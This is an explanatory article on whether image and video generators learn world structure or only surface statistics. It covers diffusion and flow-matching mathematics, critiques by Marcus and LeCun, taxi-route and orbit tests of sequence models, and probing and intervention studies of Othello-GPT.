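# World structure or surface statistics: what the systematic errors of generative models show

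## How image and video generators work, and the two hypotheses about what they learn

Image and video generators are neural networks that produce new pictures or clips, usually from a written description. Much of their output passes for photography, but they repeatedly make certain mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers, lettering on a shop sign that almost spells a word, or a ball that rolls off a table and hangs in the air. Because these mistakes follow recognisable patterns, they count as systematic errors rather than random ones, and researchers use them as evidence about what the networks have learned.

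Bad examples in the training data cannot fully explain the errors. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a generator only on photographs of five-fingered hands, and it still produced some six-fingered hands. That leaves two broad hypotheses. One is that generators learn surface statistics, meaning regularities in how the training data look, which a network can use without representing whatever produced them. Fingers usually sit beside other fingers, so adding another finger is locally a fair guess. The other is that generators learn world structure, meaning the objects, quantities and rules that produce the data, such as depth, mass, count and gravity. On that view, the errors have other causes, such as compression that loses detail or too few examples.

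### Diffusion: adding noise and learning to remove it

Most current generators are diffusion models or a close variant. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps until a picture remains. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) set out the method that later systems build on.

Adding noise takes no learning. Write $x_0$ for a training image, as a long list of pixel values between −1 and 1, and $\epsilon$ for a list of the same length filled with random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The noisy image at step $t$ is a blend of the two:

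$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the proportions of image and noise. It is the product of the factors $\alpha_s = 1-\beta_s$ for all steps $s$ up to $t$, where $\beta_s$ is the small noise variance that step $s$ adds. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and increased $\beta_s$ from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last step, the original image has less than one per cent of its initial strength.

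Training then works backwards from the noisy image. A computer picks an image, a step number and a fresh batch of noise at random, blends them, and passes the result to the network, whose task is to estimate the noise. The training loss, the quantity that training makes small, is the average squared error of that estimate:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

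Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ is its estimate of the noise, given the noisy image and the step number. The double bars with the square stand for the sum, over every pixel value, of the squared difference between the true and estimated noise. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means that this sum is averaged over the random choices of step, image and noise, and the formula has no separate term for whether fingers, spelling or gravity are correct.

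To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise $x_T$, where $T$ is the last step, and counts down to step 1. Each pass through the network subtracts a fraction of the estimated noise, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad b_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $b_t$ is the fraction of the estimated noise to subtract, and the term $\sigma_t z$ adds fresh noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$, at every step except the final one. Coarse layout appears early and fine detail late, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes as a distinctive property of the method.

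The same network also has a probabilistic meaning. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that reversing the noising process requires only one piece of information about the data, the score. The score is the gradient of the log probability, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, where $p_t(x)$ is the probability density of noisy images at step $t$. For any noisy image it gives the change, pixel by pixel, that raises the log probability fastest. A network that minimises the noise loss estimates the score up to a scale factor:

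$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) \approx -\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)$$

Removing the estimated noise therefore moves a picture towards pictures that are more probable under the distribution of the training data. Six-fingered hands have almost no probability in that distribution. Following a perfect estimate of the score in small enough steps would almost never produce one, so their appearance means that the estimate was inaccurate or the steps were too large.

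Lai and colleagues explain the link between the score and denoising through Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics. Moving a noisy image along the score by the right amount gives, up to a known scale factor, the average of all the clean images that could have produced it. While the image is mostly noise, it is compatible with hands in many different poses, so the best estimate is a blur of them all, and it becomes a definite hand only as the noise falls.

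Many recent generators use a variant called flow matching. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a broader framework that includes the paths of diffusion models as a special case. In its common form, the noisy image is a straight-line blend of noise and image, $(1-s)\epsilon + s x_0$, where the time $s$ runs from 0 to 1. The network estimates the velocity $x_0 - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the image, and the loss is again a mean squared error. The best possible estimate is again an average, this time over all the pairs of noise and image whose lines pass through the same point (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*). Diffusion and flow matching can therefore be treated together when asking what generators learn.

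### Text, compression and video

A text encoder, which is itself a network, turns the written prompt into a list of vectors. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) connected the text encoder to the image network by cross-attention. At each location in the picture, the image network computes a weight for every vector in the list and mixes the vectors in those proportions, so its noise estimate depends on both the prompt and the noisy image. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), a review of the field, credits much of the practical link between words and pictures to CLIP, a 2021 model that learned from images paired with text.

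Rombach and colleagues also ran the denoising on compressed images instead of pixels. Training the strongest pixel-based models of the time often took hundreds of GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day), and much of that computation went into detail that nobody sees. Ho and colleagues had found that most of the bits their own model needed to store an image exactly went to such detail. So Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called the autoencoder latent, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from it. With a compression factor of 8 in each direction, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. Diffusion runs on latents with the same loss as before, and the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

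Yan and colleagues, who survey models that work directly on pixels, list smoothed textures, distorted local geometry and faulty small text among the effects of this compression. The diffusion stage cannot recover what the encoder has discarded. The autoencoder may therefore contribute to errors such as a misspelt sign, regardless of what the rest of the system has learned about spelling.

Video generators extend the same design in time. They are "almost universally" latent diffusion transformers, according to *SQuad* (2026), a paper on making them faster. The encoder compresses several frames together as well as neighbouring pixels. *RGBX-Next* (2026), which adapts such models to computer graphics, gives typical compression factors of 8 by 8 in space and 4 in time, so one position in the latent represents 256 pixel positions in the clip. Some models compress more, such as Wan 2.2 5B, which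 *SQuad* lists as compressing 16-fold in each spatial dimension. A transformer, a network in which any position can draw on any other through attention, then denoises the latent. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) points out that the same weights run at every denoising step, so most of what the system has learned about motion must be stored in those weights. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) names autoregressive generation, in which a model produces a clip piece by piece and bases each piece on the earlier ones, as the other main current design.

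In the standard design of a video generator, each denoising step sharpens all the frames together, so the steps don't correspond to the passage of time in the clip. The program has no explicit code that stores a ball's position and speed and calculates where it goes next. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes something similar in Genie, Google DeepMind's family of video world models, which samples from a learned distribution of possible futures and has no explicit equations for how one state leads to the next. If such a network represents position and speed at all, it learned to do so during training.

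### The two hypotheses in testable form

Suppose that a video model has trained on many clips of balls rolling off tables of different heights. Where a ball lands depends on its speed $v$ at the edge and on the height $h$ of the table. Ignoring air resistance, the distance from the table is

$$d = v\sqrt{2h/g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A ball that leaves an 80-centimetre table at one metre a second lands about 40 centimetres out. Colour has no part in it. But suppose also that, by an accident of filming, every red ball in the clips rolled at two metres a second and every blue ball at one.

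A model that has learned surface statistics continues a new clip based on its resemblance to the training clips. It should do well, perhaps very well, on balls and tables like the ones in those clips. It should fail when a ball's appearance no longer predicts its motion as it did in training. For example, a fast blue ball should land too close to the table in the generated clip, because the blue balls in training landed close to it. Changing features that don't physically affect the fall, such as the ball's colour or the wallpaper pattern, should also shift the landing point.

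If the model has learned world structure, its output should depend on the causes of what it depicts. Doubling the ball's speed should double the landing distance, and so should making the table four times as high, whatever the ball's colour. The model should also apply the same knowledge to new cases, such as a cup pushed off a shelf. Inside the network, patterns of activation should represent speed and height and affect the output, so that changing the pattern for speed changes where the ball lands.

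Both hypotheses can be true of one network in different areas. It might handle shadows by something like geometry and collisions by resemblance to its training examples. The prompt can also make a result hard to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a falling apple, which may fall because the model has the physical dynamics of the scene right or simply because the prompt called for a fall. A test of physical knowledge therefore has to keep the outcome out of the prompt.

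### Why the training loss does not decide between them

The loss depends only on a network's estimates, not on how the network arrives at them, so a low loss on the training clips is not enough to show that the network has learned world structure. In the clips of red and blue balls, for example, colour predicts the landing point exactly as well as speed does, so a network that uses colour would have the same loss as one that uses speed.

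An extreme case makes the point more sharply. For a finite training set of $N$ images $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$, the averaging property described above gives the estimate with the lowest possible training loss. Written as an estimate of the clean image, it is

$$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x^{(i)}, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

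The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and a training image gets a larger weight the closer it is to the noisy picture. As the noise falls, one weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so sampling produces a copy of a training image. A system that only stores and retrieves training images, with no representation of balls, tables or gravity, would therefore get the best possible score on the training set.

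Generators produce pictures that are absent from their training sets, so they don't reach this minimum. Measuring the loss on images held out from training would also expose a pure copier. But held-out images normally come from the same source as the training images, so if the red balls are fast in the held-out clips too, the colour rule still works.

Learning world structure also lowers the loss. A network that represents the ball's position and speed can estimate the noise in clips unlike any single training clip, and one rule for falling may use less of the network's capacity than thousands of memorized falls. Training could therefore lead a network to learn surface statistics, world structure, or a mixture of the two.

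The loss also gives little weight to some errors that people notice at once. A ball 20 pixels across covers about a thousandth of a 512-by-512-pixel frame. If the model misplaces the ball, the squared error grows only where the ball is and where it should have been, while errors in the wallpaper's texture add up across the whole background. A model can therefore reach a low average loss and still get wrong the detail that matters most to a viewer.

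### Four kinds of test

Since the loss leaves the matter open, researchers look at how models behave in chosen cases and at what happens inside them.

An out-of-distribution test uses a case outside the range of the training data, such as an object falling from a table twice as high as any in the training clips. A model that has learned a rule for falling can apply it to the new table, while one that relies on resemblance to old clips is likely to predict the fall poorly. Such tests are hard to design for commercial generators because outsiders seldom know what the training data contained.

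A minimal pair is two inputs that are nearly identical but have different correct outcomes. For example, two opening clips might differ only in the speed of a ball, a difference that shifts the ball by only a few pixels per frame. A model that relies on overall appearance will tend to continue both clips in the same way.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a quantity from a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If a probe can recover the ball's speed from the activations on clips it wasn't trained on, then those activations contain information about speed, though the model may not use it.

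A causal intervention tests whether the information a probe finds in a model's activations affects the output. Researchers keep the input the same and change the activations, for example by shifting them in the direction that the probe associates with higher speed. If the ball in the output then lands farther from the table, the activations help determine where it goes.

### The senses of "world model"

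Much of this debate is about whether video generators are "world models", a term people use in different ways. Wang and colleagues trace the idea from cognitive science through control theory to reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, and find the same three elements in each field: observations, such as video frames; a state, which summarises the situation; and dynamics, which determine how the state changes. The dynamics can be written as $S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ in the scene ($t$ no longer counts noise steps) and $A_t$ is an action.

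*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in reinforcement learning often reserve the term "world model" for a learned function of this kind together with a predictor of reward. Others use it for general-purpose simulators that can support reasoning about what would have happened under other conditions. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead distinguishes models that represent how the world works from models that predict its future, and places OpenAI's video generator Sora closer to prediction.

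A world model is internal machinery that represents the state of an environment and how that state changes. The state is the set of facts about a scene at one moment that decide what happens next. For the ball at the table's edge, those facts include its position, its speed and the height of the drop. Wang and colleagues observe that, for large video models, "state" often means only the full record of past frames. That definition is too weak for interpreting the errors, because every video generator would have a state simply by having frames, and a ball left hanging in the air would not be evidence that it lacks one.

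## The case that generators learn surface statistics

People who hold that generators learn surface statistics give little weight to good pictures, because imitating the training data would also produce them when the scenes resemble that data. They focus on the errors, which show where imitation fails.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, made this case about OpenAI's Sora. In *No, Sora has not "learned physics"*, he wrote that the laws of physics "are about objects, not pixels", and that Sora's clips follow image prediction whenever it conflicts with physics. He also argued that six-fingered people and four-legged ants appear because the system has no underlying model of how a body is built, so a smooth continuation of the picture can include too many or too few body parts. In another post, *Sora's Surreal Physics*, he called Sora a model of how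 images change over time, not of "what entities do in the world".

In *Sora can't handle the truth*, Marcus grants that Sora generalises rather than merely copies, but thinks that it generalises the wrong thing, such as the visual texture of a chessboard. Learning that texture is not enough to ensure that a board has 64 squares or that a game has two kings.

He infers from an error that the network has no model of what it depicts, and that step is open to challenge. A network might represent a hand correctly and get the number of fingers wrong at a later stage, for instance in the decoder. The argument needs a way to tell a missing model from a faulty use of one.

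### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta when Sora appeared, builds neural networks and learned world models himself, but he objects to training them to generate pixels. In a post quoted in Futurism's *Sora Not Sorry*, he wrote that modelling the world for action by generating pixels is "wasteful and doomed to failure". The technology site The Decoder reported his reason: uncertainty about the future becomes too hard to handle when the thing to predict is high-dimensional and continuous, as video is.

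A driver on a tree-lined road needs to know where the road bends and whether the car in front is braking. A system that predicts pixels must also produce the motion of the leaves, which nobody can foresee and which doesn't affect the steering. A text model can at least assign a probability to every possible next word, but nobody can list every possible next frame of video.

LeCun judges whether a model understands the world by whether it can be used for control. In remarks that Brown University (2026) published in April, he described a world model as something that predicts the result of an action. A robot can use such a model to plan by trying several actions in it and carrying out the one with the best predicted result. Generating a film clip requires only one plausible future, but controlling a car requires predicting what will happen if it brakes now, and a beautiful clip of some other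 future doesn't help with that. He kept to this position in a September talk at a computer-vision conference. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), a Chinese report of the talk, calls "predicting pixels" a false problem in its headline.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each frame into a compact representation, and a second network predicts the representation of later frames. LeCun co-wrote one such system, LeWorldModel, in 2026. It learns how actions change the representation without reconstructing future frames, so planning takes much less computation, according to *Representation World Model* (2026), a paper on a rival method. The paper also describes how, without extra constraints, the encoder can collapse and give every frame the same representation, which makes prediction trivially easy and useless.

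LeCun's argument is stronger as a claim about efficiency than as a claim about what a generator represents. A network that uses most of its capacity to model leaves may still represent the bend in the road. Current video generators also work on compressed latents rather than pixels. His objection still partly applies to them, because the latents must keep enough detail for a decoder to redraw the leaves.

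### Testing for state from the output alone

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned the general suspicion into a measurement. They studied models that generate sequences, such as directions or game moves, in worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Computer scientists call such a world a deterministic finite automaton. Write $L(s)$ for the set of all continuations that the rules allow after a history $s$. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result on formal languages, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations (assuming that the automaton has no redundant states):

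$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \iff L(s_1) = L(s_2)$$

Here $q(s)$ is the state that history $s$ leads to. The theorem lets researchers use only a model's outputs to test whether it tracks state. They collect the continuations that the model accepts after each history and compare them with the continuations that are actually valid. A continuation counts as accepted if the model assigns every step a probability above some threshold (0.01 in the main experiments).

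An example with four street junctions shows how this works. Junction A is at the north-west corner of a city block, B at the north-east, C at the south-west and D at the south-east. Two-way streets join A to C, C to D, and D to B, but no street joins A to B.

The compression test uses two routes that end in the same place. Starting from A, the route "south" ends at C, and so does "south, east, west". From C a car can go east and then north, whichever route it took. If the model accepts "east, north" after the first route and rejects it after the second, it has made a compression error. A pair of routes scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise.

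The distinction test uses routes that end in different places. From A, "south, north" leads back to A, while "south, east, north" leads to B. The only legal next turn at either junction is south, so a model that confuses A with B still gets the next turn right every time. The confusion shows one step later, because "south, east" is possible from A and impossible from B. Vafa and colleagues call the minimal continuations that separate two states their boundary. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second, so a model that treats A and B alike has a recall of zero. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that do separate the states.

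The usual test checks whether the next step is legal, and it can miss this kind of failure almost completely. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four, played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it represents nothing about the board.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

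For their main experiment, the same researchers built sequences of compass directions from New York taxi records. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. They used three kinds of route: shortest paths, "noisy" shortest paths (found after randomly altering street lengths), and random walks.

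The models did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly every top prediction was a legal turn, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes between origin and destination pairs absent from training were the true shortest route. The researchers then added random detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal one.

| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
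|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Detours at 1% of turns caused about 30% of the shortest-path model's routes to fail. Far fewer of the random-walk model's routes failed, but that model still failed the compression test half the time.

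Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and long flyovers across other streets. To rule out scattered errors as the cause, the researchers corrupted correct routes at the model's own error rate and drew the map again. This second map was much closer to Manhattan.

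The same pattern appears in seating puzzles. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved every fully specified puzzle it was given but scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning that it often judged the same statement differently after two sets of clues with the same meaning.

### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

The taxi tests examine a model on the task it was trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model carries over to a new task. The paper draws a comparison with the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict a planet's position from the geometry of its orbit. Newton's laws explained that geometry and also applied to problems that had nothing to do with orbits.

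Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, represented as sequences of coordinates. It predicted positions in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Under Newtonian mechanics, how a system moves next depends on its state, which consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To test whether the model relied on that state, the researchers made 100 small datasets, each pairing orbits with a simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. If the copies had extrapolated from the Newtonian state, they would have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. They often didn't, and they made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

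A more direct test used the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. After further training on examples of true forces, the model still predicted forces poorly. The researchers then ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, one of them $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain distance at all. A simple predictor with access to the true state led to the correct law all five times.

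Vafa and colleagues allowed for the possibility that no model could work out a planet's mass from positions, since mass hardly affects the orbit. They revealed two true forces from each test system, so that only distance varied. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the model did no better.

In the board game Othello, the researchers found that sequence models tended instead to group together different positions with the same legal moves. This is the same mistake as merging junctions A and B because both lead only south.

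### Replies from inside the networks

Defenders of world models reply that these are small networks with very narrow training. A taxi model sees only sequences of compass directions, so its failures need not carry over to a video generator trained on millions of varied scenes. The models may also have learned a partly correct map. The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly, which is hard to do without any map.

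Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a detailed map in the activations of the random-walk model, from which they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also found that the model uses this information. In 200 scenes, they replaced the internal code for the taxi's position with the code for another intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the correct turn for the new position 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted the code for a random intersection.

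Beckmann and colleagues trace the impossible streets implied by the network's routes to the way it stores the map. Thousands of intersection codes share a few hundred dimensions, so they overlap. On long rides far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens. The code for a wrong intersection can then become the most active and promote turns that are illegal at the taxi's true position. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. In all 94 pairs of routes they examined that had failed the compression test, the activations after both routes pointed to the correct shared intersection.

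This undercuts both the claim that the random-walk model lacks a coherent map and any quick inference from strange output to a missing world model. The original verdict still looks about right for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 17.1 per cent of intersections to the same standard in the noisy shortest-path model, and 12.7 per cent in the shortest-path model. Training data seem to make most of the difference, since the noisy shortest-path model has the same architecture as the random-walk model, and random walks cover streets and turns that efficient routes avoid.

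Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) make a similar reply to the orbit result in *From Kepler to Newton*. They point out that the orbit model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. The model only partly learned the layout of space, so it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added for stability. A probe recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly from a model given the last 100 positions, and the gravitational force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 from a model given only the last two.

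The second finding is weaker than it sounds. Every sun in their data had the same gravitational strength, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the model received as input, and they did not test whether the model used the force. Still, a network that fits ellipses has learned more about orbits than surface statistics, even if it hasn't learned Newton's law. The ellipse-fitting models also predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy alone does not favor Newton's law.

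### What the view predicts for images and video

In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) describe the possibility that video models are "merely sophisticated pixel predictors". If this is true of image and video generators, their errors should be smooth locally but wrong overall, as in a six-fingered hand. Their output should become more realistic without becoming equally more accurate in its physics. Training on more footage of the same kind should limit the failures to rarer scenes but not eliminate them.

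Both taxi tests have counterparts in video. If a ball reaches the edge of a table at the same speed in two clips, after a push in one and from a ramp in the other, it should fall the same way in both, but a model that has learned surface statistics should often generate different falls. A pair of clips that differ only in the ball's speed would serve as the distinction test. An unusual event in the middle of a clip, such as a hand that stops the ball and lets it go, would act as a detour and should disrupt such a model's output more than the size of the event suggests.

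The random-walk model shows that a network with a good internal map can also fail tests of this sort. So the claim that generators learn surface statistics also needs a prediction about their internals, either that probes will not find the state of an unfamiliar scene or that causal interventions on what the probes do find will not change the output.

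## The case that generators learn world structure

People who think generators learn world structure argue that varied footage is hard to predict without representing the objects and rules behind it, so a network that lowers its training loss far enough should come to represent them. They attribute the remaining errors to limited training, such as too little footage of breaking glass, and expect these errors to become rarer as models and datasets grow.

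The idea comes from work on language models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that a model good at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) must understand what in the world produced that token. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* as calling text "a projection of the world". The phrase suits video even better, because a camera literally projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat frame.

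### From prediction to compression

Sutskever's claim relies on a link between predicting data and compressing them. If a model gives an outcome $x$ the probability $Q(x)$, an engineer can build a code that uses about $-\log_2 Q(x)$ bits for it. An outcome with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Better prediction therefore means a shorter code. This also applies to diffusion models, because their noise-prediction loss is a reweighted form of an upper bound on the bits needed to store an image.

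A short code takes advantage of whatever produced the data. Recording every frame of a thousand clips of balls rolling off tables takes far more bits than recording the look of each room, the speed of the ball and the height of the table, then calculating every fall from one rule. The rule has to be stored only once, but it saves bits on every clip.

The minimum description length principle makes this trade-off exact. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe its most direct form, the two-part code, which for data $D$ has the length

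$$L(D) = \min_{\theta}\left\{L(\theta) - \log_2 Q_\theta(D)\right\}$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to describe a model with weights $\theta$, and the second term is the number needed to describe the data using that model. With little data, the first term dominates, so a crude model gives the smallest total. A model of the process that produced the data can save more bits than it adds when the data is plentiful and varied. By this reasoning, a network trained on a large share of the world's video should learn something like geometry and mechanics.

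Sutskever extended the argument to images in a 2023 talk. His example, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, was iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which a transformer learned to predict the next pixel of an image. The representations it learned also worked well for classifying images. This is some evidence against LeCun's view that predicting pixels is a waste of effort, although recognising a dog in a photograph requires much less than knowing how it will move.

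### When a shortcut is the cheaper code

The compression argument has a gap, because the shortest code for a finite set of clips may rely on a shortcut. In the clips where red balls roll fast and blue balls roll slowly, suppose the rule "red lands far, blue lands near" takes 100 bits to describe and the true rule takes 1,000. Suppose also that one clip in a hundred breaks the colour pattern, and that the colour rule needs ten extra bits for each exception, or 0.1 bits per clip on average. The true rule, which is 900 bits longer, then gives the shorter total code only after 9,000 clips. If no clip breaks the pattern, the colour rule gives the shorter code however many clips there are.

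Real networks seem to behave in roughly this way. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) compared neural networks with the best possible two-part codes on a partly synthetic benchmark. As the training data grew, both moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the same order. But more data did not always help, because it could also make complex cues worth learning even when they were unreliable outside the training environment.

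Mitchell describes a network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions that learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because the malignant lesions in its training data more often had a ruler beside them. More photographs from the same clinics would probably have strengthened this association. The variety of the data matters more here than the amount. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), which itself defines a world model in terms of compression, identifies data diversity as what limits performance once architecture and computing budget are fixed.

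A second gap is that the usual training loss does not penalise $L(\theta)$, so nothing in it directly favours a compact rule over memorised cases. Training may favour simple solutions anyway, but Yang and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether this kind of reasoning holds for networks large enough to memorise their training sets. Their own results are encouraging. On two standard image collections, the number of extra bits a network needed to predict each batch of labels before training on it had correlations above 0.9 with its generalisation error. But the test images in those collections resemble the training images, so a network that relies on a shortcut could also do well on them.

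So compression gives a reason to expect generators to learn world structure when the data are varied enough that shortcuts compress them poorly. Whether a network trained only to predict does learn it is an empirical question, and the best-known evidence comes from a board game.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like.

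Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games, such as "E3, D3, C4". The network's only task was to predict the next move. It had no information about the rules, the two colours or the grid layout of the board. One version learned from 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

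Before training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29 per cent of the time. This fell to 0.01 per cent after training on synthetic games and 5.17 per cent after training on championship games. To test for memorisation, the researchers removed every synthetic game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. A network trained on the rest still had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

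Making legal moves doesn't prove that the network tracks the board. Li and colleagues therefore trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. The probes were small two-layer networks that could have worked out part of the board state themselves, so the researchers also trained probes on an untrained Othello-GPT for comparison. The error rate was 26.2 per cent on the untrained network and 1.7 per cent at the best layer of the network trained on synthetic games.

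In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023), Kenneth Li explained the next step with a story about a crow. The crow sits outside a window, hears two people call out their Othello moves, and begins to call legal moves itself. One day the players find birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the current board. The arrangement could be a coincidence or a by-product. But if somebody rearranges the seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only on the new board, it must be using the seeds to choose its moves.

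To do the same with the network, the researchers chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe gave that square a different colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers otherwise drew on unaltered information and partly restored the original board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

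A second set of 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the average error was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edits. This result is the hardest to explain by surface statistics, because the network cannot have learned which moves usually follow a board that no list of moves leads to. It must have applied something like the rule for legal moves to the altered board.

### A simpler code for the board, and later checks

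Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, had failed to find the board, with error rates above 20 per cent. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced this failure to how the network stores the discs. It records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the code for a black disc changes on every turn. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for those trained on black, white and empty.

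This made the edits much simpler. If $x$ is the list of activations at a layer and $p$ is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", the researchers computed

$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength of the push. Adding this one vector at each layer turned an opponent's disc into the player's own as far as the predictions were concerned, with 0.10 errors on average. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. The simplicity also answers a worry about the original probes, since a linear probe has little capacity to work out a board that isn't already there.

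Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal board does not explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the internal board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, which suggests that the network uses both the board and some shortcuts.

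Later work has mostly upheld the original finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. After training on all the synthetic games, each model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to 3–6 per cent, and were 22–37 per cent for models trained on championship games.

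In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tested how well the original network follows the rules through a whole game. The probability it assigned to illegal moves stayed low but increased as the game went on, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. Linear probes could also detect from its activations whether a move in the game so far was illegal, and which rule it broke. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the network uses this information.

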